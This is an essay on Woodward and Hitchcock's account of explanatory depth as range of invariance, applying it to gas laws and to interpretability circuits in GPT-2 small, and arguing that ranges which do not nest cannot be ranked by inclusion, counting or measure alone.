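# Ranking explanations whose ranges of invariance do not nest

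## What it means for an explanation to hold over a range

In the philosophy of science, explanatory depth is how good an explanation is, given that it explains at all. Two true explanations of the same event can differ in depth. "The car sped up because the driver pressed the accelerator" explains something, but an account of how the engine turns fuel into motion explains more. Philosophers were slow to work out what makes one explanation deeper than another. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, Woodward and Hitchcock (2003) describe the second half of the twentieth century as dominated by the idea that every successful explanation must appeal to a law of nature. Its best-known version is Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, on which explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular circumstances. On this view, a true generalization is either a law or an accident,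 and only laws explain, which leaves little room for degrees of depth.

In James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock's interventionist account, an explanation shows how its outcome depends on certain conditions, and it is deeper the wider the range of changes under which that dependence holds. The idea is also relevant to a newer kind of explanation, in which researchers trace a behaviour of a neural network to a small part of the network and check the claim on only some inputs.

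### What the outcome depends on

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give explanations a standard form. An explanation states the actual values of some variables and adds a generalization, which is a claim that one variable depends on others in a stated way, such as Y = f(X). The value of the outcome follows from the two together. One of their examples is the height of a particular plant:

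Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Y is the plant's height, X₁ the amount of water it received, X₂ the amount of fertilizer, and U an error term for unknown influences. The coefficients a₁ and a₂ give the height that each unit of water or fertilizer adds. Suppose, for illustration, that a litre of water adds half a centimetre and a gram of fertilizer adds a fifth of a centimetre. A plant that received 20 litres and 50 grams should then be 20 centimetres tall, plus the error U.

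This equation is not a law of nature, but Hitchcock and Woodward count it as explanatory provided that it correctly answers some what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. For example, the equation implies that this plant would have been 22 centimetres tall with 24 litres of water. If that is at least roughly right, the equation has captured something that the height depends on.

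A plant could end up with 24 litres in ways that would make the comparison unfair, so the account considers only interventions on X. Woodward (2000) gives the full conditions in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*. An intervention must be the sole source of the change in X, it must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and it must not be correlated with Y's other causes, apart from those on the path through X. Delivering the extra water from a high-pressure hose that damages the plant fails the second condition, because the damage also affects the plant's height. Giving more water to the plants in the best light fails the third, because the watering is then correlated with another cause of growth. An intervention need not involve a human being, or be something anyone could carry out in practice.

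This definition uses the word "cause", which looks circular in a theory of causal explanation. Woodward concedes that it rules out reducing causation to something non-causal. He denies that it is viciously circular, because it refers only to *other* causal relations, such as those between the intervention and X or between Y and its remaining causes, and does not presuppose that X causes Y. An experimenter can therefore establish that she has intervened on the water before she knows whether water matters. This reply seems sufficient for comparing explanations, which does not require a reduction.

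A testing intervention is an intervention on X for which the generalization predicts a changed value of Y. Giving the plant 4 more litres of water while withholding 10 grams of fertilizer is not a testing intervention, because with the invented numbers the two changes cancel and the equation still predicts 20 centimetres. Considering only testing interventions excludes some well-known pseudo-explanations. One that Woodward takes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon argues that Mr Jones does not get pregnant because he is a man who regularly takes birth control pills, and all men who do so fail to get pregnant. The deduction is valid and its premises are true, but no change in Mr Jones's pill-taking would change the outcome.

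### The range, the threshold and the depth thesis

Woodward (1997) observes in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that the plant equation may hold for modest changes in water and fertilizer, but will certainly fail for extreme ones or if someone heats the plant to 1,000 °C. A generalization's range of invariance is the set of interventions and changes under which it continues to hold. "Hold" here means hold approximately, so a range always requires a tolerance, the largest error at which the generalization still counts as holding.

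A range of invariance includes ways of changing a variable as well as the values it takes. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine someone who pours a large part of the season's water on the plant on the last day of the season. The equation may hold for that total when the water arrives evenly throughout, but the plant will not shoot up overnight. Both procedures set X₁ to the same value, but the equation is invariant only under the even watering.

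Every generalization, even an accidental one, continues to hold under some changes in its surroundings. The plant equation does not depend on the price of tea, and neither does the fact that all the coins in someone's pocket are dimes. Invariance of this kind is not enough to make a generalization explanatory, so Hitchcock and Woodward require that it also be invariant under at least some testing interventions. The correlation between barometer readings and storms fails this requirement. The two go together reliably because falling air pressure produces both, but if an experimenter repeatedly fixes the barometer's dial at a high or low reading picked at random, storms will come and go as before and the correlation will disappear.

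They also suggest that an explanatory generalization must hold under all testing interventions within some neighbourhood of the actual values. Galileo's law of free fall, h = at², relates the height of a drop to its duration. Suppose we add to the left-hand side a term that equals zero only at a few chosen heights. If a body was in fact dropped from one of those heights, the altered law still gives the right answer for each of the others, so it passes some testing interventions, but it fails at every height in between. Hitchcock and Woodward liken it to a stopped clock and deny that it explains anything.

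Generalizations that meet the threshold for explanation can still differ in depth. The depth thesis is that one generalization explains more deeply than another if it is invariant under a wider range of interventions. Hitchcock and Woodward treat this as equivalent to saying that it can be used to answer a greater range of what-if questions. A theory of the physiology of plant growth would presumably still hold in conditions where height no longer increases linearly with water and fertilizer. It would therefore explain the plant's height more deeply than the equation does, though the equation would still provide a shallow explanation.

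The case for the thesis rests on the view that explanations should show what an outcome depends on. A generalization that stays correct under more changes does this better. Hempel held instead that an explanation shows that its outcome was to be expected. His view gives no such reason to care about range, because a narrow generalization that covers the case at hand makes the outcome just as expected as a broad one does.

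### Range is not scope

A generalization's range of invariance is the range of changes to a system under which it continues to hold, whereas its scope is how many other systems, or kinds of system, it fits. Woodward's example is a version of Hooke's law with the constant of one particular sort of spring. Very few things may obey it, perhaps a single spring, yet it may hold for that spring under many different stretches and in many different surroundings, so its scope is tiny and its range wide. Conversely, the generalization that the microwave radiation left over from the big bang has the same temperature everywhere has enormous scope, but it is doubtful that any testing intervention on that temperature is well defined.

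For Hitchcock and Woodward, an explanation's depth depends only on its range. Their argument against scope starts from a law that joins Galileo's law to the Boyle-Charles law of gases. The joint law covers more systems than Galileo's law but explains no better why a stone took three seconds to fall. They use a case from biology against Philip Kitcher, who holds that explanations improve by bringing many phenomena under few patterns of derivation. One neural circuit occurs in animals as different as snails and humans, another in a single species of snail, and the generalizations about both may be invariant under the same interventions. They say the first circuit's wider occurrence does not make explanations that cite it deeper. The joint law case is persuasive, but the snail case will not convince a committed unificationist, because it relies on the intuition in dispute.

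### Circuits in neural networks

In machine learning, a circuit is a piece of software and shares only its name with the snail's circuit of nerve cells. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. One can draw this computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

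Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that predicts the next word of a text, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model continues with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses it, partly because names, places, objects and sentence templates can all be varied in a controlled way. Wang and colleagues generated their prompt distribution, meaning a set of prompts and their frequencies, from 15 templates with random names, places and items. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the score the model gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one. The average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

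Researchers intervene on activations to find out which components matter. The basic technique is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) breaks it down into three runs. In the first, the model reads the Mary prompt, and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it reads the prompt with one word changed, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", so the right answer becomes "John". The third run repeats the second, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved value from the first. If the answer shifts towards "Mary", that activation was enough, in this context, to carry the difference between the two prompts.

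Wang and colleagues used a refinement that patches only chosen paths between components. Working backwards from the output, they found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. They interpret the circuit as finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. On the Mary prompt, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output.

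An explanation of this kind can sound right and be wrong, so researchers test it by ablating the rest of the network and looking at what remains of the behaviour. Ablating a component means replacing its activation with something uninformative. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, where no name is the obvious answer. For a head that writes out a name, the average preserves the fact that it writes a name but loses which name it is. Resample ablation uses the component's value on one other input, such as the Mary sentence with three unrelated names in it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in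 Transformers* (2026) reports a finding by Miller and colleagues (2024) that scores for the same sort of test can change substantially with the ablation method.

The score in question is faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone, with the rest of the network ablated, reproduces the behaviour of the full network. For Wang and colleagues the circuit's average logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so that it kept 87% of the performance. "The rest" meant the other attention heads. They left the model's other main components, its multilayer perceptrons, running throughout. Later work often uses a normalized score, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives as

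faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average measure of success for the circuit C, for the full model M, and for the model with everything ablated, ∅. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole, and 0 that it does no better than the ablated model. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same ratio for circuits that do sums. Other researchers compare whole probability distributions instead of a single score, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

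A circuit can be highly faithful and still leave out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit alone would be perfectly faithful but would include only half of the mechanism. They found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

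### A circuit claim as a generalization

A claim about a circuit has the form that Hitchcock and Woodward require. The outcome Y is the model's preference for one name over the other. The claim is that Y depends on the names in the prompt through the circuit's heads, in a specified way, and that variation in the other heads makes little difference. We can use the claim to answer what-if questions. For example, if the second clause had read "Mary gave a drink to", the model would have preferred "John". Changing that word is a testing intervention. Ablating the heads outside the circuit is a different kind of change, because Y should stay roughly the same if the claim is right. A faithfulness test combines the two changes. It varies the prompts while holding the attention heads outside the circuit at uninformative values, and checks whether the model still gives the right answers.

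The claim thus has a range of invariance, which is the set of prompts and interventions on activations under which it holds to within some tolerance. Other prompts to GPT-2 small belong to the range because they are changes to the same system. Whether a similar circuit exists in the larger GPT-2 medium, which Wang and colleagues examined only preliminarily, is a matter of scope. The procedure they attribute to the heads also suggests where the range might end. If the model discards names that occur twice, a prompt that repeats both names should make it less accurate. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The full model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against under 1% before. An extra mention of John instead of Mary did not hurt performance. Wang and colleagues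 did not claim to understand what the heads do when both names are repeated.

Suppose two teams propose different circuits for the Mary prompt. The first team's circuit holds whether the opening clause reads "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", but only under mean ablation. The second team's circuit holds only for "Mary and John", but under both mean and resample ablation. Both are well above the threshold, and each correctly answers some what-if questions that the other gets wrong. The depth thesis favours the wider range, but Woodward noted in 2000 that comparing ranges by whether one contains the other orders only some pairs. These two ranges overlap and neither contains the other, so that comparison doesn't settle which explanation is deeper.

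## Comparing ranges by inclusion, and where that stops

Calling one range of invariance wider than another seems to require a way to measure the size of a set of interventions, and it isn't obvious how to do that. A temperature can take infinitely many values, and there is no natural common scale for heating a gas by ten degrees and doubling its pressure. In his 1997 paper, Woodward asked where such a measure would come from. He gave no general answer, but pointed out that many comparisons don't need a measure because one range lies entirely inside the other.

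### Two models of the same data

His example comes from a textbook by the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan. It has four measured variables and two equations, with error terms U and V:

X₃ = b₃₁X₁ + b₃₄X₄ + U

X₄ = b₄₂X₂ + b₄₃X₃ + V

Woodward leaves the variables abstract, but they could describe two neighbouring shops. X₃ and X₄ are the shops' prices, and X₁ and X₂ are their costs. Each owner sets a price based on the shop's own costs and the other shop's price. The coefficient b₄₃ is the amount the second owner adds to her price when the first shop's price goes up by a pound.

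Substituting the second equation into the first removes X₄ from the right-hand side:

X₃ = b₃₁X₁ + b₃₄(b₄₂X₂ + b₄₃X₃ + V) + U

Collecting the X₃ terms and dividing by Δ = 1 − b₃₄b₄₃ leaves an equation for the first price in terms of costs alone. The same steps work for the second price. The result is the reduced form of the model, whereas the original pair of equations is its structural form:

X₃ = a₃₁X₁ + a₃₂X₂ + U′

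X₄ = a₄₁X₁ + a₄₂X₂ + V′

where a₃₁ = b₃₁/Δ, a₃₂ = b₃₄b₄₂/Δ, a₄₁ = b₄₃b₃₁/Δ and a₄₂ = b₄₂/Δ. Both forms imply exactly the same statistical relationships among the four variables, so nobody could tell them apart by watching costs and prices.

Suppose each owner passes on the whole of any rise in costs and half of any rise in the other shop's price, so that b₃₁ = b₄₂ = 1 and b₃₄ = b₄₃ = 0.5. Then Δ is 0.75, and the reduced coefficients are a₃₁ = a₄₂ = 1.33 and a₃₂ = a₄₁ = 0.67. If the first shop's costs rise by a pound, both forms of the model predict that its price will rise by £1.33 and its neighbour's by 67p. The first price rises by more than a pound because the neighbour's increase feeds back into it.

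The structural and reduced forms differ in which coefficients stay fixed when something other than costs changes. Suppose the second owner stops paying attention to the first shop's price, so that b₄₃ falls to 0. The other three structural coefficients stay the same, but Δ becomes 1 and the four reduced coefficients become 1, 0.5, 0 and 1. Someone using the structural form has to correct one coefficient, while someone using the reduced form has to estimate all four again.

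The reduced form lacks a property that Woodward calls coefficient invariance. A model has this property if one can intervene on each coefficient without changing any of the others. Woodward adds it to the more familiar requirement that the equations keep holding when the variables on their right-hand sides change. He reasons that if each coefficient stands for a distinct mechanism, it should make sense to interfere with one and leave the rest alone. A system that meets both conditions behaves to some extent like a machine whose parts can be changed independently.

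The two forms also give different predictions for interventions on the prices. Suppose the local council fixes the first shop's price at a pound more than the owner would have charged. This overrides the first structural equation but leaves the second in place, so the second shop's price should rise by 50p. The reduced form has no prices on its right-hand sides, so it implies that the second price will not move.

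If the structural form describes the real mechanisms, the reduced form holds under interventions on the two costs, and the structural form holds under those and also under interventions on prices and on single coefficients. The first set of interventions is then a proper subset of the second. Woodward concludes that "any properly behaved measure" will assign the structural form the larger range, and that the depth thesis requires only comparative judgements of this kind.

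If the two owners had instead always ignored each other's prices, and the reduced equations had described how each price really depends on both shops' costs, a parallel argument would have shown that the structural coefficients were the entangled ones. Among models that fit the same data equally well, at most one can satisfy both invariance conditions. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the data alone which range contains the other, and has to intervene or know something about the mechanisms to find out.

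### A ranking with gaps

In his 2000 paper, Woodward applies the same reasoning to a car. He takes the example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo, who proposed measuring how "large" or "important" a set of changes is. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find an accurate relationship between the pressure on the accelerator and the car's top speed. A hill, a headwind, a different fuel mixture or a clean set of spark plugs will disrupt that relationship. The engineering principles that govern the engine hold under all these changes, and to a very good approximation, anything that disrupts the principles also disrupts the relationship between pedal and speed.

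Woodward then concedes that comparison by inclusion "yields only a partial ordering", because for many pairs of generalizations neither range is a proper subset of the other.

A partial order is a relation, written ≤, that meets three conditions: A ≤ A for every A; if A ≤ B and B ≤ A, then A and B are the same; and if A ≤ B and B ≤ C, then A ≤ C. "Is part of" is a partial order on regions. Kent is part of England and England is part of the United Kingdom, so Kent is part of the United Kingdom. A partial order can leave two things unrelated; neither Kent nor Wales is part of the other. A total order, such as the order of numbers by size, is a partial order in which any two things are related.

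Set inclusion is reflexive, transitive and antisymmetric, but some sets are not comparable, so ranges of invariance are only partially ordered. Generalizations are ranked by their ranges, though two different generalizations can have the same range. Judged by range alone, they are then equally deep, which is different from being incomparable. Any third explanation deeper than one of two equally deep explanations is also deeper than the other, but this need not hold when the two are incomparable.

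Where inclusion ranks two generalizations, it gives only their order. Suppose that the range of G₁ lies within that of G₂, which lies within that of G₃. We cannot tell from inclusion alone whether the step from G₁ to G₂ is bigger than the step from G₂ to G₃, or whether any of the three ranges is large. A relationship that survives slightly more changes than a very fragile one has the wider range but may still be fragile. Woodward thinks we can make such judgements, because researchers in each science treat some changes as especially important, but this requires more than inclusion.

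Logical implication is the wrong way to rank generalizations when neither one's range of invariance includes the other's. Woodward points out that the conjunction of Mendel's law of segregation and Galileo's law of falling bodies implies Mendel's law but is not invariant under a wider range of interventions than Mendel's law alone.

### What every measure agrees on

Woodward's remark about properly behaved measures suggests another way to fill the gaps. Perhaps some pairs of ranges do not nest, but every reasonable measure still agrees about which is larger. No such pairs exist if "reasonable" means only monotone. A monotone measure m gives each set of interventions a size and never gives a set less than any of its subsets. For any two ranges A and B,

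A lies within B exactly when m(A) ≤ m(B) for every monotone measure m.

If A lies within B, then m(A) ≤ m(B) for every monotone measure m, by the definition of monotone. To prove the converse, suppose that A does not lie within B. Then A contains an intervention i that B lacks. Let m give size 1 to every set that contains i and size 0 to every other set. This measure is monotone, because any set that has a subset containing i must also contain i. It makes A larger than B, since m(A) = 1 and m(B) = 0.

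The same construction shows that for every pair of incomparable ranges A and B, two monotone measures give opposite rankings. A contains some intervention i that B lacks, and B contains some intervention j that A lacks. The measure that puts all its weight on i makes A larger, and the measure that puts all its weight on j makes B larger.

The same result holds when every intervention counts instead of just one. Suppose the ranges contain finitely many interventions, each with a positive weight, and the size of a range is the sum of its weights. The interventions that A and B share add the same amount to both, so A is larger if the interventions that only A covers weigh more in total than those that only B covers. If i has a weight of 1 and every other intervention has a weight of 0.01, A is larger unless B covers a hundred or more interventions that A does not. Even then, A would be larger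 if the other interventions had small enough weights. Giving the heavy weight to j instead of i gives B the same advantage.

Even when one range includes another, the ranking can depend on whether the weights are positive. A monotone measure may give no weight to the extra interventions under which the structural model still holds, and then the structural and reduced forms tie. To rank the structural model strictly higher, as Woodward wanted, a measure must give those interventions some weight. This seems a mild requirement, but it is not part of the definition of a monotone measure.

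All monotone measures agree on how to rank two ranges exactly when one range includes the other. Ranking any other pair requires choosing a measure and defending the choice.

### Two circuits that inclusion cannot rank

Circuits in neural networks can easily produce such a pair. Take the indirect object prompts again and divide them into two families. In P1 the opening clause reads "Mary and John", and in P2 it reads "John and Mary". Testing each family under both mean and resample ablation makes four conditions. Suppose that two research teams have proposed circuits A and B for the behaviour, and that each circuit is faithful enough in three of the four:

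| Prompt family | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A and B hold | only A holds |
| P2 | A and B hold | only B holds |

Circuit A correctly predicts what the model would prefer on a P1 prompt if the heads outside the circuit took their values from another prompt, which B gets wrong. B correctly predicts the corresponding preference for P2. Neither range contains the other, and counting cells doesn't rank them either, because each range has three.

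Weighting the cells can rank either circuit first, depending on the weights. If each of the two shared cells has a weight of 0.25, P1 with resample ablation 0.4, and P2 with resample ablation 0.1, then circuit A scores 0.9 and circuit B 0.6. Swapping the last two weights reverses the scores. Someone might defend the first set of weights if they expect mostly P1 prompts, or the second if they expect mostly P2 prompts.

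Inclusion still ranks many other circuits on this grid. One that holds only on P1 prompts under mean ablation is shallower than both A and B, and one that holds in all four cells is deeper than both. The grid has sixteen possible ranges, counting the empty one, and inclusion ranks 65 of the 120 pairs they form. On a grid with ten cells, it ranks only about 11% of pairs. These proportions treat every set of cells as equally likely. They probably understate how often inclusion can rank two circuits, because a circuit that passes a demanding test will often pass the easier ones too. But they suggest why finer testing tends to produce more incomparable pairs.

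### Do the gas laws nest?

Incomparable ranges would matter less if serious scientific rivals usually nested. One of Woodward's main examples of nesting is a pair of gas laws. For one mole of gas at pressure P, volume V and temperature T, the ideal gas law is

PV = RT

where R is a constant, and the van der Waals law is

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

The constants a and b in the van der Waals law differ from gas to gas. The constant a reflects the attraction between molecules, and b reflects the space they take up. According to Woodward, for any given gas the van der Waals law holds wherever the ideal gas law does, and also in some circumstances where the ideal gas law breaks down, such as when attraction between the molecules becomes important.

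Whether that is true depends on how accurately a law must hold, and nitrogen is a counterexample at a strict tolerance. The errors below are this report's own calculations from published constants. Attraction between molecules makes a real gas take up less room than an ideal one, and the size of the molecules makes it take up more. At low pressure, the two effects cancel at the Boyle temperature, and the gas obeys the ideal gas law almost perfectly. Nitrogen's Boyle temperature is about 327 K, or 54 °C.

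The van der Waals law also has a Boyle temperature, at which b = a/RT. For nitrogen, the handbook values a = 1.370 L²·bar/mol² and b = 0.0387 L/mol give a Boyle temperature of 426 K, about a hundred degrees too high. At the actual Boyle temperature, 327 K, the law therefore predicts a net attraction that nitrogen no longer shows.

Estimating the size of the mistake requires nitrogen's real volume, which the virial equation gives:

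PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V²

B and C are coefficients that depend on temperature, and further terms are negligible at these pressures. NIST's *Index of Semiconductor Process Gases* lists both. B is −1.2 cm³/mol at 320 K and 0.4 at 330 K, so it is about −0.1 at 327 K, and C is about 1,320 cm⁶/mol². A mole of ideal gas at this temperature and 10 bar would take up 2,718.8 cm³. Using roughly that value for V, B/V is about −0.00003 and C/V² about 0.00018, so real nitrogen takes up only 0.015% more. In the van der Waals law, B corresponds to b − a/RT, which is 38.7 − 50.4 = −11.7 cm³/mol. This is more than a hundred times the real B in magnitude and makes the predicted volume 0.43% too small.

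The same calculation for other conditions gives these results:

| Nitrogen at | Volume of one mole, from B and C | Error of ideal gas law | Error of van der Waals law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 327 K, 10 bar | 2.719 L | −0.015% | −0.43% |
| 327 K, 30 bar | 0.908 L | −0.15% | −1.3% |
| 150 K, 1 bar | 12.40 L | +0.58% | +0.01% |
| 150 K, 10 bar | 1.173 L | +6.3% | +0.02% |

At a tolerance of 0.1%, the ideal gas law holds at 327 K and 10 bar, but the van der Waals law does not. At 150 K and 1 bar, the van der Waals law holds and the ideal gas law does not, so neither law's range contains the other's.

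A tolerance of 0.1% is strict but reasonable for nitrogen. *A Reference Equation of State for the Thermodynamic Properties of Nitrogen* (Span et al., 2000) puts the uncertainty in the gas's density at 0.01% between 270 and 350 K at pressures below 120 bar. The result also holds despite the uncertainty in the coefficients. NIST gives an uncertainty of 3% for B, which at 150 K could shift the calculated volume by about 0.02% at 1 bar and 0.2% at 10 bar. We can therefore be sure that the van der Waals law meets the tolerance at 1 bar, but not at 10 bar. At 327 K and 10 bar, the ideal gas law would miss the tolerance only if B were wrong by more than 2 cm³/mol.

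A defender of the van der Waals law could choose other constants, since the usual ones come from the conditions near which nitrogen turns liquid. Lowering a to 1.05 reduces the error at 327 K and 10 bar to about 0.01%, but raises it to 0.2% at 150 K and 1 bar. Adjusting both constants could do better at these points. Each choice of constants is still a separate generalization with its own range, so we have to check each time whether that range contains the range of the ideal gas law.

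### How tolerance changes the ranking

Loosening the tolerance to 1% supports Woodward's claim only if we also limit the pressure. Up to 10 bar, the ideal gas law's range lies within the van der Waals law's at all the temperatures that NIST tabulates, from 77 to 1,000 K. If we allow higher pressures, the ranges again only partly overlap. At 327 K and 30 bar, for example, the ideal gas law is within the tolerance and the van der Waals law is not.

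The range of G at tolerance t is the set of conditions under which G errs by at most t. The range of G lies within the range of G′ at every tolerance exactly when G′ errs no more than G under every condition. If G′ never errs more than G, it holds wherever G does, whatever the tolerance. If G′ errs more than G under some condition, then at a tolerance equal to G's error there, G holds under that condition and G′ does not. For example, at tolerances from 0.015% up to just under 0.43%, only one of the two gas laws holds at 327 K and 10 bar.

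Hitchcock and Woodward say that one generalization can improve on another by being more accurate or by having a wider range, and they suggest that accuracy might be a separate virtue from depth. They note that the two improvements often come together. Special relativity is more accurate than Newton's laws at low speeds, where Newton's laws are already approximately true, and it also holds at high speeds. By the rule above, a theory that is at least as accurate as its predecessor everywhere has a range that contains its predecessor's at every tolerance.

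But they also describe cases in which accuracy and depth compete. The physiological theory of plant growth, for example, might not exactly reproduce the simple equation for height. They think this is common in the biological and social sciences, where low-level generalizations drawn directly from observation are often more accurate in their own domains than the deeper theories. They contrast an older institutional economics, which was descriptively accurate but shallow, with modern theories of industrial organization, which abstract from the details of particular firms. They conclude that depth is "not one-dimensional". This competition also affects the comparison of ranges once a range is defined with a tolerance for error, because a strict enough tolerance excludes the deeper theory from some conditions under which the simple generalization holds, and the ranges no longer nest.

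There may be other grounds for thinking the van der Waals law deeper. Hitchcock and Woodward say that perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation is to turn something a rival explanation leaves in the background into an explicit variable. Galileo's law of fall holds only near the Earth's surface, whereas Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius and so also cover falls on Mars. The van der Waals law similarly includes the attraction between molecules and their size. The parallel is imperfect, because we can make sense of changing a planet's mass, but it is less clear what it would mean to change the size of nitrogen's molecules and still have nitrogen. Even if including these factors is a good reason to prefer the van der Waals law, it does not make the ranges nest.

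For circuits, changing the tolerance can reverse a ranking. Suppose that the errors of A and B, measured as the distance between each faithfulness score and 1, are as follows:

| Circuit | P1, mean | P1, resample | P2, mean | P2, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

At a tolerance of 0.10, these numbers give the earlier grid, and the circuits are incomparable. At 0.07, A holds only on P1 prompts under mean ablation, while B holds on both families under mean ablation, so B has the wider range. At 0.20, A holds everywhere and B fails on P1 prompts under resample ablation, so A has the wider range. Two researchers could agree on every measurement but disagree about which circuit explains the behaviour more deeply, because they set different tolerances for faithfulness.

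When ranges overlap or are entirely separate, Hitchcock and Woodward say it may be reasonable to prefer the generalization that is more accurate in the region of overlap, or the one whose range contains the actual values more "squarely". For example, if G keeps holding when we lower X but not when we raise it, and G′ holds for changes in both directions, we might prefer G′. The first suggestion does not favor either circuit at a tolerance of 0.10, because their ranges overlap on the two mean-ablation cells, and A is more accurate on P1 prompts while B is more accurate on P2 prompts.

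The second suggestion is harder to apply because prompts, unlike amounts of water, do not lie along a line. On one natural reading, it favours the circuit that survives more changes to the rest of the network on the prompt whose completion we want to explain. That would be circuit A for "When Mary and John went to the store" and circuit B when the names are swapped. Someone who wants to explain how the model handles both prompts would still have no ranking.

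## Why counting or measuring interventions does not settle the ranking

No measure is the obvious choice for comparing ranges that don't nest. The most likely candidates are the number of interventions in a range and, for quantities such as litres of water, the range's length. Hitchcock and Woodward speak of a "wider" or "greater" range without saying how to compute its size.

### Counting interventions

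Marcellesi (2012), in *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, considers the most literal reading, on which a generalization is deeper if it is invariant under more interventions. He objects that every explanatory generalization is invariant under infinitely many interventions, so their number cannot explain why some generalizations are deeper than others. He also rejects readings that appeal to the importance or variety of the interventions.

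His example is a car with a manual gearbox, where X is the position of the gear stick and Y is the gear the car is in. Suppose the generalization linking X and Y still holds when he puts the stick into third with a particular movement of his right hand. It will also hold if he makes the movement very slightly faster or further to the left, and there are infinitely many movements as similar to the original as we like. Any generalization that meets the threshold for explanation must be invariant under at least one intervention, so by the same reasoning it is invariant under infinitely many.

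The argument concerns possible interventions, since a gear stick is only ever moved finitely many times. Hitchcock and Woodward can hardly object, because their account is about what would happen under hypothetical interventions. Marcellesi also assumes that possibility is dense, meaning that between any two movements, however similar, there is another possible one. He calls this plausible and cites the philosopher David Lewis in its defence. Some physicists suspect that space comes in smallest steps, but that doesn't obviously threaten the assumption, because Hitchcock and Woodward's account allows interventions that are only conceptually possible.

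A more contentious assumption is that two movements of the hand count as two interventions even when both put the stick into third gear. We could instead count only the values that interventions give X. A gear stick with five forward gears, reverse and neutral has seven positions, so a generalization that covers all seven would rank above one that covers only the five forward gears.

Hitchcock and Woodward can't adopt this rule, because they treat different ways of setting X to the same value, such as watering the plant evenly or mostly on the last day, as different interventions. Even with the rule, the count would be infinite for continuous quantities. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that an explanatory generalization must hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, and any neighbourhood around 20 litres contains infinitely many amounts of water. For such quantities, Marcellesi's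 conclusion follows from their condition, without relying on Lewis.

Another option is to group all the interventions that have the same effect on Y. This ignores small differences in how someone holds the watering can, but a generalization may hold under only some of the interventions in a group. With the invented numbers used earlier for the plant equation, 20 litres of water spread over the season and 50 grams of fertilizer produce a plant 20 centimetres tall. If someone pours on another 20 litres on the last day, the plant may still be 20 centimetres tall, but the equation now predicts 30. The two interventions then belong to the same group, but the equation holds under only the first, so we can't say whether the group belongs to its range.

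Marcellesi's argument needs one more step, because infinite sets can differ in size. There are more real numbers than whole numbers, for example. Mathematicians count two sets as the same size if they can pair off their members with none left over. The amounts of water between 0 and 1 litre pair off with those between 0 and 10 litres if we match each amount with ten times itself. Every interval of a continuous quantity, however short, therefore has as many members as every other, so we cannot rank intervals by counting their members.

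Karl Popper met the same difficulty in the 1930s when ranking theories by testability. He held that a theory is easier to test the more possible observations it forbids, but every theory that forbids anything forbids infinitely many, because a forbidden observation joined with any other is also forbidden. Popper concluded that counting them was no help, since the number was the same for all theories. He instead compared classes of forbidden observations by inclusion, and called two theories non-comparable by that method if neither class contained the other. Comparing ranges of invariance raises the same problem, although a range contains the conditions under which a generalization holds rather than the observations it forbids.

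### Counting kinds of intervention

Kinds of intervention are often few enough to count. On the grid for circuits A and B, each kind combines a prompt family with an ablation method, and each circuit holds in three of the four combinations.

Suppose someone splits P1 into prompts about a store and prompts about a park, and each circuit does as well on both halves as it did on the whole. There are now six kinds, and A leads by 5 to 4. If she had split P2 instead, B would have led by 5 to 4. In general, dividing P1 into *m* families and P2 into *n* gives these scores:

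A: 2*m* + *n*

B: *m* + 2*n*

A therefore leads by *m* − *n*. This lead depends only on how finely we divide the two families, and dividing them differently changes nothing in the network or either circuit.

Even with categories that researchers already have, such as Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, the ranking depends on which templates a team writes. If another team wrote eight templates with the names in one order and seven with them in the other, A would win by 23 to 22. Adding two templates to the group of seven would put B ahead.

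The same trouble arises outside circuits. *The problem of granularity for scientific explanation*, a dissertation on how finely to divide the variables in causal models, argues that a phenomenon rarely has only one level of detail at which it can be explained causally. It also argues that several proposed measures of explanatory power fail to identify the deeper of two explanations when they work at different levels of detail. If no level is privileged, then neither is any list of kinds to count.

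### Length and volume

When X is a quantity, a range can have a length even though it contains infinitely many values. Suppose an electric motor turns 9 times a second, and two generalizations relate its speed to how much it vibrates. One holds from 1 to 10 turns a second, and the other from 8 to 30. Both ranges contain the actual speed, and neither range contains the other. The first range is 9 turns a second long, and the second is 22.

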